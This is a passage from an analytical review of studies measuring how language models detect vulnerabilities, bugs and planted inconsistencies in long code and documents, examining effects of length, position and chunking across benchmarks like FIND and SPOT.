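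The 530 files in each regression contain only five different vulnerabilities, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 530 independent files would. If one of the five were unusually sensitive to position, it would affect a fifth of the data. A logistic regression with a single slope also can't detect a dip in the middle, since its curve can only rise or fall. The case against a middle dip therefore depends on the researchers' grids of size and position.

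The longest of these files, at about 6,700 tokens, fills more than 80% of Llama 3's context window but only about 5% of GPT-4o's. In the retrieval experiments by Veseli and colleagues, accuracy stayed high at the end of the input however full the window was. In the bug-finding tests, accuracy there was low whether the window was nearly full or nearly empty, so something other than the share of the window in use must affect it.

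### What chunking recovered

Sovrano and colleagues then tried chunking on the 794 real files. They cut each file into pieces of up to 6,500, 3,000, 1,500 or 500 characters, without breaking any line, and gave each piece to the model with the same prompt. The table gives recall on whole files, then recall with whichever of the four sizes worked best.

| Model | Path traversal | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
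|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.2 → 42.8 (500) | 32.2 → 45.2 (1,500) | 18.3 → 30.9 (500) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 47.6 → 55.2 (3,000) | 43.2 → 65.7 (500) | 23.6 → 42.8 (500) |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.0 → 49.5 (1,500) | 48.1 → 55.4 (1,500) | 23.3 → 27.8 (1,500) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.4 → 53.3 (1,500) | 46.9 → 63.6 (500) | 19.2 → 37.6 (500) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 → 65.7 (6,500) | 46.6 → 63.0 (500) | 24.3 → 40.4 (500) |
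| GPT-4o | 57.1 → 66.6 (6,500) | 51.4 → 65.0 (1,500) | 30.9 → 40.7 (500) |

Recall rose in all 18 cases, from an average of about 38% to about 51%, so the models still missed nearly half of the vulnerabilities. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of more than 37%, is relative to the starting level. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of four sizes using the same files on which they report results.

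The best size for the pieces of code depended on the type of flaw. For path traversal, the two strongest models did best with the largest pieces. For cross-site scripting, most models did best with pieces of 500 characters, about half of a typical function in these files. A model could notice a dangerous-looking line in a piece that short, even though it could hardly understand the program from it.

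Precision fell because false alarms increased. The paper doesn't tabulate the new precision, but its accuracy figures suggest how bad the problem could be. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest recall for SQL injection, at 65.7%, but only 12.2% of its verdicts on the pieces were correct. Since most of the pieces contained no vulnerability, it must have raised false alarms on most of the clean ones. GPT-4 Turbo reached nearly the same recall on pieces of the same size, with 46.2% of its verdicts correct.

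Most of the false alarms came from lost context. For example, all the models flagged a line that built a database query from a user's input, because the code that made the input safe was in another piece. The researchers suggest including the definitions of the relevant variables in each piece. This should help with these three flaws because they all depend on how a program cleans its input.

Some of the gain in recall may come from extra guesses rather than shorter input. A file of 8,000 characters becomes at least 16 pieces of 500, and the model can name a line in each piece instead of one line in the whole file. With 16 guesses instead of one, it will find more vulnerabilities even if it is no better at reading shorter code.

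### Input order when the model knows that something is broken

Developers often learn of a bug when a test fails. Finding the code responsible is called fault localisation. *Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat on 501 faults from Java projects and 207 from Python projects. The models received a failing test, the error trace, and the functions that ran during the test, and were asked to rank the ten most suspicious functions.

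In one experiment, only the order of the functions changed. The most favourable order put the faulty function first, followed by the others in the order in which the program called them. The least favourable order was the reverse. GPT-4o mini's first choice was right for 57.4% of Java faults in the most favourable order and 19.4% in the least favourable. For Python, the share fell from about 33% to 2.6%.

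They also tried orders in between, which they scored with Kendall's tau, (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the number of pairs of functions in the same order as in the favourable list and *D* is the number in the opposite order. Tau runs from 1 for an identical list to −1 for a reversed one. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini put the faulty Java function in its top three.

| Kendall's tau | Faulty function in the top three |
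|---|---|
| 1 (faulty function first) | 70.9% |
| 0.5 | 38.6% |
| 0 (random) | 33% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −1 (faulty function last) | 26.3% |

Most of the drop happens between the first two rows, which looks more like an advantage for being first than a steady decline down the list. Reversing the list also changes the order of all the other functions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty function's position.

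The bias appeared even in short inputs. In the shortest quarter of the Java prompts, which were under 1,876 tokens and contained six functions on average, reversing the list lowered the share of correct first choices from 79% to 44%. Rafi and colleagues also renamed the functions in case the models recognised these well-known bugs from training. A gap of about 20 points remained, so memorised code wasn't the main reason for the bias.

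Splitting the list of functions nearly removed the gap. The researchers gave the model up to 50 functions at a time, then fewer, and included its current ranking in the next prompt. The table gives the percentage of Java faults for which the model's first choice was right.

| Functions per prompt | Faulty function first | Faulty function last |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5 | 33.9 |
| 30 | 52.1 | 34.9 |
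| 20 | 49.3 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 42.1 |

With smaller prompts, the worst case improved by about 8 points and the best case lost 12, which narrowed the gap between them but hardly changed their average. Results depended less on where the bug was, but the model didn't get better at finding bugs overall. Developers may still prefer smaller prompts, since they don't know in advance where a bug is.

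Two opposite biases may have cancelled out when the model was given ten functions per prompt. Lists of about six functions showed a strong bias in favour of faulty functions that came first. Splitting can't have changed lists that short, so their bias presumably remained. The totals could then balance only if the faulty function gained something from coming last in the longer lists, perhaps because it was in the final prompt, when the model settled its ranking. With ten functions per prompt, the model also listed the faulty function in its top ten more often when it came last (72.3%) than when it came first (67.5%), which fits this explanation.

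Another option is to put the most suspicious code first. When Rafi and colleagues ordered the functions with DepGraph, a specialised fault-finding program, the language model's first choice was right for 48.3% of the Java faults, compared with 33% to 35% when they ordered the functions by length or by simpler methods. However, DepGraph's own first choice was right for about 60% of the faults, so asking the language model to re-rank DepGraph's list made the result worse.

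### Less attention to late code, or the first suspicious line?

One explanation for the end effect in vulnerability detection is that models make less use of code near the end of the input. The causal mask could cause this bias because it favours early tokens.

Another explanation is that the model reports the first suspicious line it meets. The prompt had room for only one line. Web code has many safe lines that look like cross-site scripting, and the further down the real vulnerability is, the more of these lines come before it. If each 500-character block of ordinary code had a 5% chance of containing a line that the model would wrongly report, the chance of reaching the vulnerability without a false report would be 63% in the 10th block (0.95^9) and 14% in the 40th (0.95^39). Detection would then drop steeply towards the end even if the model read every line equally well.

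Sovrano and colleagues found that the lines models wrongly reported were spread fairly evenly in files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, but clustered in the first 6,000 characters in files of 16,000 and 25,000. A habit of reporting the first suspicious line would produce this cluster, but so would neglect of late code, because a model that mostly uses the top of the file will also make its mistakes there.

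The researchers' third explanation is that models may have learned from similar code to expect vulnerabilities in the first 10,000 characters of a file, where most of the real ones in their collection were. This is a guess, and it would be hard to distinguish from weak attention by looking at the models' answers alone.

File size could help decide between the explanations. If a model stops at the first suspicious line, code that comes after the vulnerability shouldn't matter, so a vulnerability 2,000 characters from the top should be as easy to find in a long file as in a short one. If the model's attention weakens as the text gets longer, the vulnerability should be harder to find in the long file. The curve is steeper for position than for size, which fits stopping early slightly better. But the separate regression on size can't show which explanation is right, because larger files also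 contain later positions.

The fault localisation results suggest that stopping early isn't the full explanation. The models there could name ten functions instead of one, yet GPT-4o mini included the faulty Java function in its ten only 35.2% of the time when it came last in the input, compared with 86% when it came first. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model given a long list of functions could still fill all ten places with early suspects.

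When a model misses a vulnerability late in the code, it either reports no bug or names the wrong line. The vulnerability study scores both as misses, but counting them separately would help explain why models miss late bugs. Many "no bug" answers would suggest that models neglect late code, while many wrong lines would suggest that they stop searching early. The difference matters to users because asking for every suspicious line instead of one should recover many late bugs if models stop early, but few if they barely use the late code.

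### Why the two position results may differ

The choice of models probably doesn't explain why one study found a dip in the middle and the other a decline towards the end, because both tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The lengths also overlap, since the longest vulnerable files fall within the 500 to 16,000 tokens that Lee and colleagues used.

The results most likely differ because of the code surrounding the bug. Lee and colleagues had removed every other syntax error, so nothing before the planted error looked like it. Their task was close to a needle-in-a-haystack test and produced a similar pattern. Sovrano and colleagues surrounded each vulnerability with code from the same project, which often handles user input in similar ways. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking lines to the Python stacks would test this explanation. If the dip in the middle became a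 decline towards the end, the lookalikes would be the cause.

The methods of analysis also differ. With only five depths and five runs at each, chance could create or hide a dip. The sloping curves of the vulnerability study would also hide one, even though its grids are finer. The disagreement may be smaller than the names "lost in the middle" and "lost in the end" suggest.

Position may matter much less in short pieces of code. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools with some new experiments, tested six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on single functions. A vulnerability's position within the function had no significant effect, and F1 scores were higher for longer functions. But recall was around 85% and F1 only about 0.65, which implies that roughly half of the models' reports were false alarms. A model that calls most functions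 vulnerable will show little position effect, because it doesn't need to find the faulty line to be right. The higher F1 scores for longer functions may also reflect fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses.

### Whole code repositories

In *∞BENCH* (also called InfiniteBench), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on much longer code. For the Code.Debug task, they took Python packages of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, joined each package's files into one, and planted an obvious error in one function. The errors included unclosed brackets, undefined names and infinite loops.

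The researchers first asked models simply to find the error. None could find even an unclosed bracket, so the researchers added four answer options, each naming a function, one of which contained the error. GPT-4 chose correctly in 39.6% of 394 cases, where guessing would give 25%. If it guessed whenever it couldn't find the error, it found the error in about 19% of cases. Kimi-Chat scored 18.0% and Claude 2 scored 2.3%. These scores are below 25% because an answer that named none of the options counted as wrong.

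To score 39.6%, GPT-4 needed a prompt that told it to find the functions named in the options and repeat their code before judging them. When asked to think step by step, it scored 15.7%. Repeating the code put the four candidates close together, just before the answer. A user without answer options can't use this prompt, because no one has narrowed the search to four functions.

Zhang and colleagues also report no consistent effect of position, but that result shouldn't be applied to bugs. They analyzed three tasks, and the two they discuss are looking up a string and identifying a speaker whose name was missing from a film script. Even a position analysis of Code.Debug would be hard to interpret, because they cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model, which may have removed the faulty function from some packages.

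### Newer models

The models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, and tests of newer models mostly measure something other than finding a bug in a given text. *WitnessGym* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether coding agents, models that can run commands and edit files, can validate a bug by writing a test that exposes it. One experiment used 400 cases, all with a reversed condition, such as a program that acts when a user isn't logged in instead of when the user is. The cases fell into four groups by the length of their "execution context", roughly the part of the program's run that leads to the bug.

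Every agent did worse on longer contexts. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, succeeded in 80% of cases with short contexts and 52% of cases with long ones. The success rate fell by 36 percentage points for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 44% to 20% for OpenHands with Devstral-2-123B. With about 100 cases in each group, these drops are too large to be due to chance. The decline appeared whether or not the agents received the execution context.

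This is good evidence that longer contexts still go with worse results in 2026, even when the type of bug stays the same. But it doesn't show that the agents overlooked bugs, because an agent could understand a bug perfectly and still fail to write the test. *WitnessGym* notes that in a longer context, the agent has to reconstruct more intermediate steps and more of the setup before its test can trigger the bug.

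Models can also struggle to fix bugs in long code. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on real software problems. For each problem, the models received a description and 64,000 tokens of code, including every file they needed to change, and had one attempt to write a fix. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of 100 problems, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Many fixes had incorrect line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist, so the models may have found some of the bugs but failed to write a usable correction.

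GPT-5-nano did much better as an agent, fixing 31 of 100 problems by reading and editing the code in small steps. Its conversations usually stayed under 30,000 tokens, and the successful ones tended to be shorter. Raju and colleagues point out that this doesn't show length caused the failures, since harder problems also take more steps.

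## How well do models find contradictions in long documents?

A contradiction in a report is harder to locate and confirm than a software bug, which usually has a line number and can be demonstrated with a failing test. A reader has to compare separate passages and decide whether they conflict. Researchers have mostly studied the problem by planting contradictions, first in fairly simple documents and later in long professional ones.

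ContraDoc, a dataset that Li and colleagues published in 2024, belongs to the first group. It contains news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles, and each altered document has one contradictory sentence. In one example, Zully donated her kidney in one sentence and never donated it in another. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 79% of the ContraDoc documents with a contradiction, but also 30% of those without one. If one document in ten had a contradiction, those rates would produce about 27 false alarms for every 8 correct flags.

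### How FIND works

The best evidence on long documents comes from FIND (Finding INconsistencies in Documents), the benchmark Lovering and colleagues built with financial experts. It has 375 test documents with a median length of 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages, and a quarter of them are longer than 78,000 tokens. There are 75 documents from each of five sources:

- reports on employment and the economy from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics
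- presale reports, in which the financial company S&P Global analyses bonds before they go on sale
- quarterly filings by public US companies
- disclosures that US cities, school districts and other local bodies publish when they issue bonds
- non-fiction books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library

Each inconsistency in FIND took an average of two hours to plant, annotate and review. The conflict is numeric in 204 documents. One school district's table gives total enrolment as 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208. Another 108 conflicts are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table. The remaining 63 are conceptual. One filing classifies revenue expected more than a year later as a short-term liability. An accountant could spot that error from the sentence alone, so not every error in FIND is a distributed inconsistency.

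The model is prompted to report every contradiction except grammar and spelling mistakes. The prompt also includes a warning that each answer will be graded, so the model should give only its best results. This warning may lead the model to leave out contradictions it is unsure of, which would lower recall.

For each suspected inconsistency, the model quotes the conflicting passages and describes the conflict. GPT-4.1 then judges whether any of these matches the planted error. The score is recall, so a model gets full credit for a document if any item on its list matches. On a sample of 200 answers, agreement between GPT-4.1 and human graders was 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

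The judge accepts incomplete evidence if the model clearly found the error. Lovering and colleagues also measured how closely the passages models copied matched those the experts selected, and GPT-5 averaged only 33 out of 100. Part of the gap comes from small differences in wording and in where a quotation starts. Still, a user may have to look up some of the conflicting passages even when the model describes the problem correctly.

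### Results by type of document

The table shows the percentage of planted inconsistencies that each of four models found. The GPT-5.5 figures come from *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), a later article from Kensho, the company where most of the FIND researchers work.

| Source | Average length (tokens) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
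|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-statistics reports | 10,000 | 83 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Presale reports | 12,000 | 49 | 71 | 67 | 83 |
| Quarterly filings | 63,000 | 20 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Books | 109,000 | 23 | 45 | 52 | 63 |
| Bond disclosures | 123,000 | 21 | 40 | 43 | 60 |
| All | 63,000 | 39 | 61 | 64 | 76 |

Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched GPT-5 on the labour-statistics reports but found less than a third as many of the errors in the quarterly filings. In the syntax-error test, models that did equally well on short code also differed widely on long code. A trial on short documents is therefore a poor way to choose a model for checking long ones.

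The stronger models also wrote more before answering. GPT-5 produced about 11,000 tokens per document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13,000. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b produced 2,700 and found 6% of the errors. But output length can't fully explain the results, because Google's small open model Gemma 3 27B produced fewer than 1,000 tokens and found 23%.

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 by 17 points on bond disclosures and 16 on presale reports, but by only 5 on the labour-statistics reports, where there was little room for improvement. The gap between the easiest and hardest sources shrank from 44 points to 32. GPT-5.5 still missed 40% of the planted errors in bond disclosures, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. Kensho lists long documents, evidence that appears late and structural errors among the remaining weaknesses.

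### How much of the decline comes from length?

Recall is lowest for the two sources with the longest documents, but it doesn't always fall as documents get longer. GPT-5 found 73% of the errors in quarterly filings and 67% in presale reports, although the filings are about five times as long on average.

This exception is weak evidence, because the 6-point difference could be chance. With 75 documents per source, each of the two scores is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the filings than on the presale reports. The filings' average length is also misleading, because a few very long ones pull it up. Of the 75 filings, 54 have fewer than 50,000 tokens.

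Comparing documents of similar length better separates the effect of length from that of document type. The next table gives the average recall of all tested models, with the number of documents in brackets.

| Source | Under 10,000 tokens | 10,000–20,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 30,000–40,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-statistics reports | 72% (52) | 63% (9) | 45% (6) | 54% (3) | – |
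| Presale reports | 43% (32) | 33% (38) | 34% (5) | – | – |
| Quarterly filings | – | 0% (1) | 44% (12) | 26% (26) | 22% (6) |
| Books | 100% (1) | 41% (7) | 32% (7) | 30% (6) | 13% (30) |
| Bond disclosures | – | 67% (1) | 39% (3) | 31% (4) | 17% (39) |

Document type affects how many errors models find. Among documents under 10,000 tokens, the models found 72% of the errors in labour-statistics reports and 43% in presale reports. Lovering and colleagues think the labour-statistics reports are easier because they tend to consist of a few tables with simple analysis.

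Recall also generally falls as documents of the same type get longer. For books, it drops from 41% at 10,000–20,000 tokens to 13% above 100,000. Many combinations of source and length include only a few documents, but the trend appears in all five sources, which makes it more credible.

Lovering and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a linear regression that controlled for the source and the type of inconsistency. With each additional 10,000 tokens, recall fell by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3 for OpenAI's o3. If the decline is steady, the share of errors GPT-5 finds would be about 23 points lower at 100,000 tokens than at 10,000.

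In the regression, length, source and type together account for only 13% of the variation in whether GPT-5 found an error. The researchers call the link with length a correlation because the errors in longer documents may also be subtler or need more evidence. Ruling that out would require putting the same error into texts of different lengths.

The results are also limited because the researchers gave the models at most 105,000 tokens of each document to save computing costs. Up to 83 of the 375 documents were longer than that, depending on the model's tokenizer, and were truncated. The researchers scored these documents like the others, which was mostly fair because truncation removed evidence from only two documents, and only for the Gemma 3 models.

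Disclosures of 110,000 and 250,000 tokens reached the models at about the same length, so FIND can't show how recall changes beyond 105,000 tokens. The average of 123,000 tokens for bond disclosures also overstates how much text the models received. Answers were limited to 20,000 tokens, but no model consistently reached that limit, so truncated answers don't explain the low recall on long documents.

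### What FIND can show about position

Lovering and colleagues didn't deliberately vary error position. The evidence is on average 30% of the way through the document, and three quarters of it is within the first 17,000 tokens. FIND therefore has few errors near the end of a document, where detection was worst in the vulnerability study.

The researchers compared the documents in which all seven closed models missed the error with those in which at least one found it.

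| | All seven missed it | At least one found it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 78 | 297 |
| Median length (tokens) | 76,198 | 26,860 |
| Median position of the evidence | 27% | 16% |
| Share of errors that are structural | 45% | 25% |

The errors that nobody found were further into the text, but they were also in longer documents and more often structural. About 61 of the 78 were in books or bond disclosures. Because these features occur together, the comparison can't show that position made the errors harder to find.

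Structural errors were hard even for the strongest models. GPT-5 found 54% of them, compared with 68% of numeric errors and 70% of conceptual ones, possibly because some structural errors are omissions. If a report promises a cost breakdown in a table that has no such column, the model has to notice that the column is missing, without a second passage that contradicts the promise.

The model's reports were also concentrated near the start. For about 75% of them, the average position of the evidence was in the first half of the document. Lovering and colleagues call this an early-document bias, but most of the planted errors were also in the first half, and the models never received the ends of the longest documents. Accuracy was similar throughout the document, with 49% to 59% of reports correct in each quarter. This is weak evidence about missed errors, because a model that mostly ignored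 the second half could still be right about the few problems it reported there.

### Errors that nobody planted

FIND's documents also contained mistakes that their original authors had missed. To see how many of these GPT-5 had found, financial experts graded the items it reported that didn't match the planted error, using 25 documents from each source. They judged 52.5% of these items to be real inconsistencies, and 66.6% to be either real or otherwise helpful to the user. Including the planted errors it found, roughly 60% of GPT-5's reports were correct.

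GPT-5 did even better on 50 research papers about language technology. Two of the FIND researchers judged that 136 of the 196 inconsistencies it reported were real. Kensho estimates a yield of about three previously undiscovered inconsistencies per research paper and one per financial document. None of the inconsistencies changed a paper's conclusions, but most authors would probably want to fix them.

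Recall was much lower for some real errors than for planted ones. Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found mistakes, mostly in the sums of long tables. The best models found 7% to 11% of these mistakes. Of the 50 research papers, 25 contained an inconsistency that their authors had corrected in a later version, and GPT-5 found it in 12 of them.

Length can't explain the poor result on the financial reports, which average 48,000 tokens and are shorter than the documents in FIND. Each error takes more evidence to find, an average of 19 passages or table cells compared with five in FIND. The errors had also survived any checks the publishers made, so they are probably harder to find than a typical mistake in a first draft. A model that finds 64% of planted errors can therefore find far fewer in some real documents. About half of the other errors GPT-5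 flagged in this kind of document were real, so its list can contain several useful findings and still miss the error that matters.

Models also found five inconsistencies in drafts of Lovering and colleagues' own paper, including a test set listed as having 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. But the researchers later found another by hand, which the models had missed over several runs. The columns of an appendix table were in the wrong order, so its figures didn't match the results in the main text.

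### Chinese financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested error-finding on a larger set of mostly shorter documents. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 mainly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The paper's introduction gives the average length as 3,784.6 words, but one of its tables gives 4,544.7.

The errors range from impossible dates to conflicts between passages, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. GPT-4o wrote the errors from examples supplied by experts, then removed those that didn't suit the context. Five financial experts reviewed the rest. A model got credit only if it copied the faulty sentence and chose the correct error type from 15 options.

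GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 score in the main test, at 48.3%, but it may have had an advantage because it had generated and screened the errors itself. On errors that required reasoning, such as contradictions and wrong calculations, its recall was 57%, compared with 44% for two finance students who checked a sample of 100 documents. However, 85% of the errors the students reported were correct, compared with 28% of those GPT-4o reported.

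The best F1 scores were 58% to 60% on research reports, which are short, and only 10% to 17% on company bylaws and prospectuses, the longest documents. As in FIND, length and document type vary together. He and colleagues also varied the kinds of error by document type, planting more conflicts between clauses in contracts and more wrong dates and calculations in research reports. Their separate test set has only 24 very long documents, from 32,000 to 120,000 words, with 83 errors in total, so scores at those lengths are rough.

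To study position, they divided each document into a beginning, middle and end. The table gives their scores for nine models, in percent.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
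| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

He et al. conclude that models are best at finding errors near the end of a document, followed by the beginning, and worst in the middle. The average scores fit that order, with 10.4% at the end, 7.1% at the beginning and 6.5% in the middle. But without Qwen3-14B, the average for the middle would be slightly higher than for the beginning. The advantage of the end is more consistent, as seven of the nine models scored highest there.

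Even that result is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of errors in each segment, and GPT-4o isn't among the nine models. Qwen3-14B's position scores are at most 23%, but its F1 score on the full benchmark is 43%, so the position analysis must have used a different measure or a different set of documents. The three segments also contained different errors, so one segment may have had easier ones.

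The models here found errors more easily near the end, the opposite of what Sovrano and colleagues found when they moved vulnerabilities through code. Those models could name only one line per file, whereas the models here could list any number of errors. The opposite results are therefore at least compatible with the models checking code having stopped at the first suspicious line.

### Software design documents

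Detection can also drop sharply in documents that take up only a small part of the context window. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of Japanese design documents from Fujitsu and asked whether the two documents in each pair were consistent. The researchers had planted two defects in the second document of each pair, for example by changing a process ID from "execute" to "execution". They used five pairs for each range of lengths and tested each pair ten times. The table gives the percentage of defects the models found.

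| Length (Japanese characters) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 87 | 96 | 96 |
| 500–1,500 | 82 | 93 | 92 |
| 1,500–2,500 | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| 2,500–4,000 | 70 | 88 | 91 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 56 | 83 | 89 |
| 5,000–6,000 | 13 | 48 | 47 |
| 6,000–7,000 | 8 | 14 | 33 |

GPT-4o's recall fell from 96% to 89%, then dropped to 47% once the documents passed 5,000 characters. The test procedure probably contributed to this sudden drop, which doesn't resemble the steady decline in FIND. Before checking the documents, the model had to rewrite them in Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings clearly. Fukuda and colleagues found that some information disappeared during this step, especially in longer documents, and the model couldn't report a defect that was missing from its copy.

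In other cases, the rewritten text was complete and the model still missed the defect. The paper doesn't report how often each problem occurred, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from failing to detect defects. With only five pairs of documents at each length, one unusually difficult pair could lower a score considerably, however many times the researchers ran it.

Rewriting the data in Markdown still helped with short documents. In documents of up to 500 characters, GPT-4 Turbo found 33% of the defects and GPT-4o found 53% when they worked directly from the original spreadsheet data. Both found 96% after the Markdown step. For GPT-4o, poor formatting in a very short document lowered recall almost as much as increasing the length to between 5,000 and 6,000 characters. But the benefit is limited in practice, because nearly 70% of the design documents in a car-industry trial were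 longer than 5,000 characters.

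## Is length the cause, or are errors in long texts harder to see?

In FIND, recall fell as documents got longer, but the errors in the longer documents may also have been subtler. Users need to know whether length or difficulty caused the drop, because splitting a document into pieces can only help the model find errors that it can recognise.

### Four ways to test for a length effect

Researchers have used four designs, and each can prove something different:

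- They compare texts that are naturally short with texts that are naturally long, as in FIND. The results apply directly to real documents, but they show only that length and missed errors go together.
- They pad a text around a fixed error. If the model then finds the error less often, the padding is responsible, though it may have done its harm by distracting the model and not by its length.
- They move a fixed error through a text of fixed length, as Sovrano and colleagues did with vulnerabilities. A change in detection proves a position effect, but not a length effect.
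- They cut out the page that holds the error and give the model only that page. If the model now finds an error that it missed in the full text, something about the rest of the text was getting in the way. If it still misses the error, length wasn't the only problem.

### What else changes along with length

Five other things can affect detection when a text grows, and the designs control for them to different degrees.

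| | Comparing texts | Padding | Moving the error | Cutting out the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Often differs | Same error, new text around it | Same | Same |
| Other real flaws | More | More, unless the padding is clean | Same number | Fewer |
| Plausible false candidates | More | More, unless the padding is blank | Same number, different order | Fewer |
| Distance between conflicting passages | Usually greater | Greater if padding goes between them | Changes if only one passage moves | Both must fit on the page |
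| Limit on the number of reports | Tighter for the length | Tighter for the length | Same | Looser for the length |

A false candidate is a passage that looks wrong but isn't. False candidates matter most when a critic can report only a few errors. Suppose it can list ten, and a text contains one real error and nine false candidates, and all ten look equally suspicious. The critic always lists the real error. In a text four times as long, with one real error and 36 false candidates, it lists the real error 10 times in 37, or 27% of the time. Recall falls by almost three quarters, even though the critic reads each line as well as before.

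Other real flaws compete for places on the list in the same way.

Testing the page on its own changes almost everything in the table at once, so it can show that the rest of the text hurt error detection, but not how the text had that effect.

### One page instead of the whole paper

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used the page-cutting design on real errors. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 scientific papers published since 2024. They collected the errors from retraction notes and PubPeer, a website where readers point out flaws in published papers, and kept only those the papers' authors had acknowledged. Fifty-nine of the errors led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

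The models received each full paper, with its figures, and had to list every error and its location. They got credit if the location was right and GPT-4.1 judged that the description matched the known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.1% recall, and several models had close to zero.

The precision figures may be too low, because every report that didn't match a known error counted as a false alarm. Experts reviewed the models' reports on a few of the papers and found only one real, unlisted error, a surface area in the wrong unit. But in FIND, experts judged that about half of GPT-5's reports that matched no known error described real errors.

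One false candidate that misled o3 was in a chemistry paper, which gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but used 0.2 in its experiments. o3 wrongly called this a contradiction. The lower figures were for the final mixture, and 0.2 was for the acid before the chemists added it. The paper mentioned the concentration in the final mixture only once and never spelled out the conversion.

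Length is unlikely to be the main reason for the low recall on SPOT. Its papers average about 12,900 tokens, close to the length of FIND's presale reports, where GPT-5 found 67% of the planted errors. The models and subjects differ, but the errors also differ in difficulty. The papers' authors and reviewers had missed many of the errors in SPOT.

To measure the effect of length more directly, Son and colleagues took 36 of the errors and gave five models only the page containing each one. The table shows the percentage-point change from the full paper to the single page.

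| Model | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 | +13.5 |
| o3 | +3.7 | +8.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Each of the 36 errors is worth 2.8 points, so on average Gemini 2.5 Pro found about five more errors and o3 about three more, while Claude and Llama each found less than one more.

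### Why a small gain points to weak recognition

Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the errors when it sees only the right page, and that it still finds a share *s* of those when it reads the whole paper. Its recall on full papers is *rs*, so the gain from cutting out the page is

*r* − *rs* = *r*(1 − *s*).

A model that recognises 80% of the errors when given only the page, but loses half of them in the full paper, would gain 40 points from the shorter input. A model that recognises only 4% and also loses half would gain 2 points. The gain can never be larger than *r*, the share of errors the model recognises on the page, so it is small for any model that recognises few of them.

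Son and colleagues report only the changes in recall for this test, but the models' overall recall gives a rough upper limit on their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 9 of the 91 errors in full papers. Even if all nine were among the 36 errors in this test, its recall here would be about 26% with the full paper and 39% with the right page. It would still miss about 60% of the errors when given the right page. By the same calculation, recall with the right page would be at most 17% for Claude, 5% for Llama and 1% for Qwen.

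So weak recognition explains most of the misses for these four models. It probably explains most of o3's misses too, since about two thirds of the errors o3 found within four attempts were in equations and proofs, which this test left out.

Length can still matter. Gemini lost 13.5 points of recall in full papers. If its recall on single pages was at most 39%, that loss was at least a third of what it could recognise. Qwen found almost nothing in either single pages or full papers, so its result can't show whether length affects it. Son and colleagues conclude that processing a long text often masks a model's true ability to detect errors. Their numbers support this for Gemini and o3, but hardly for the other three models.

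The comparison also has limits that could raise or lower the gain. Son and colleagues excluded 37 errors in equations and proofs, because mathematical papers often depend on notation and results from earlier pages. They also excluded errors that span several sections. Both kinds of error could have been harder to find from a single page. The test therefore can't show how length affects the detection of inconsistencies between distant parts of a paper.

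For the errors that remain, the page is also a hint. Someone had to know where the error was to choose the page, and the model then had to search only that page instead of the whole paper. This would help even a model that reads long texts well, because one page has fewer passages to mistake for errors. A fairer comparison would give the model every page in turn and count the false alarms on pages without errors.

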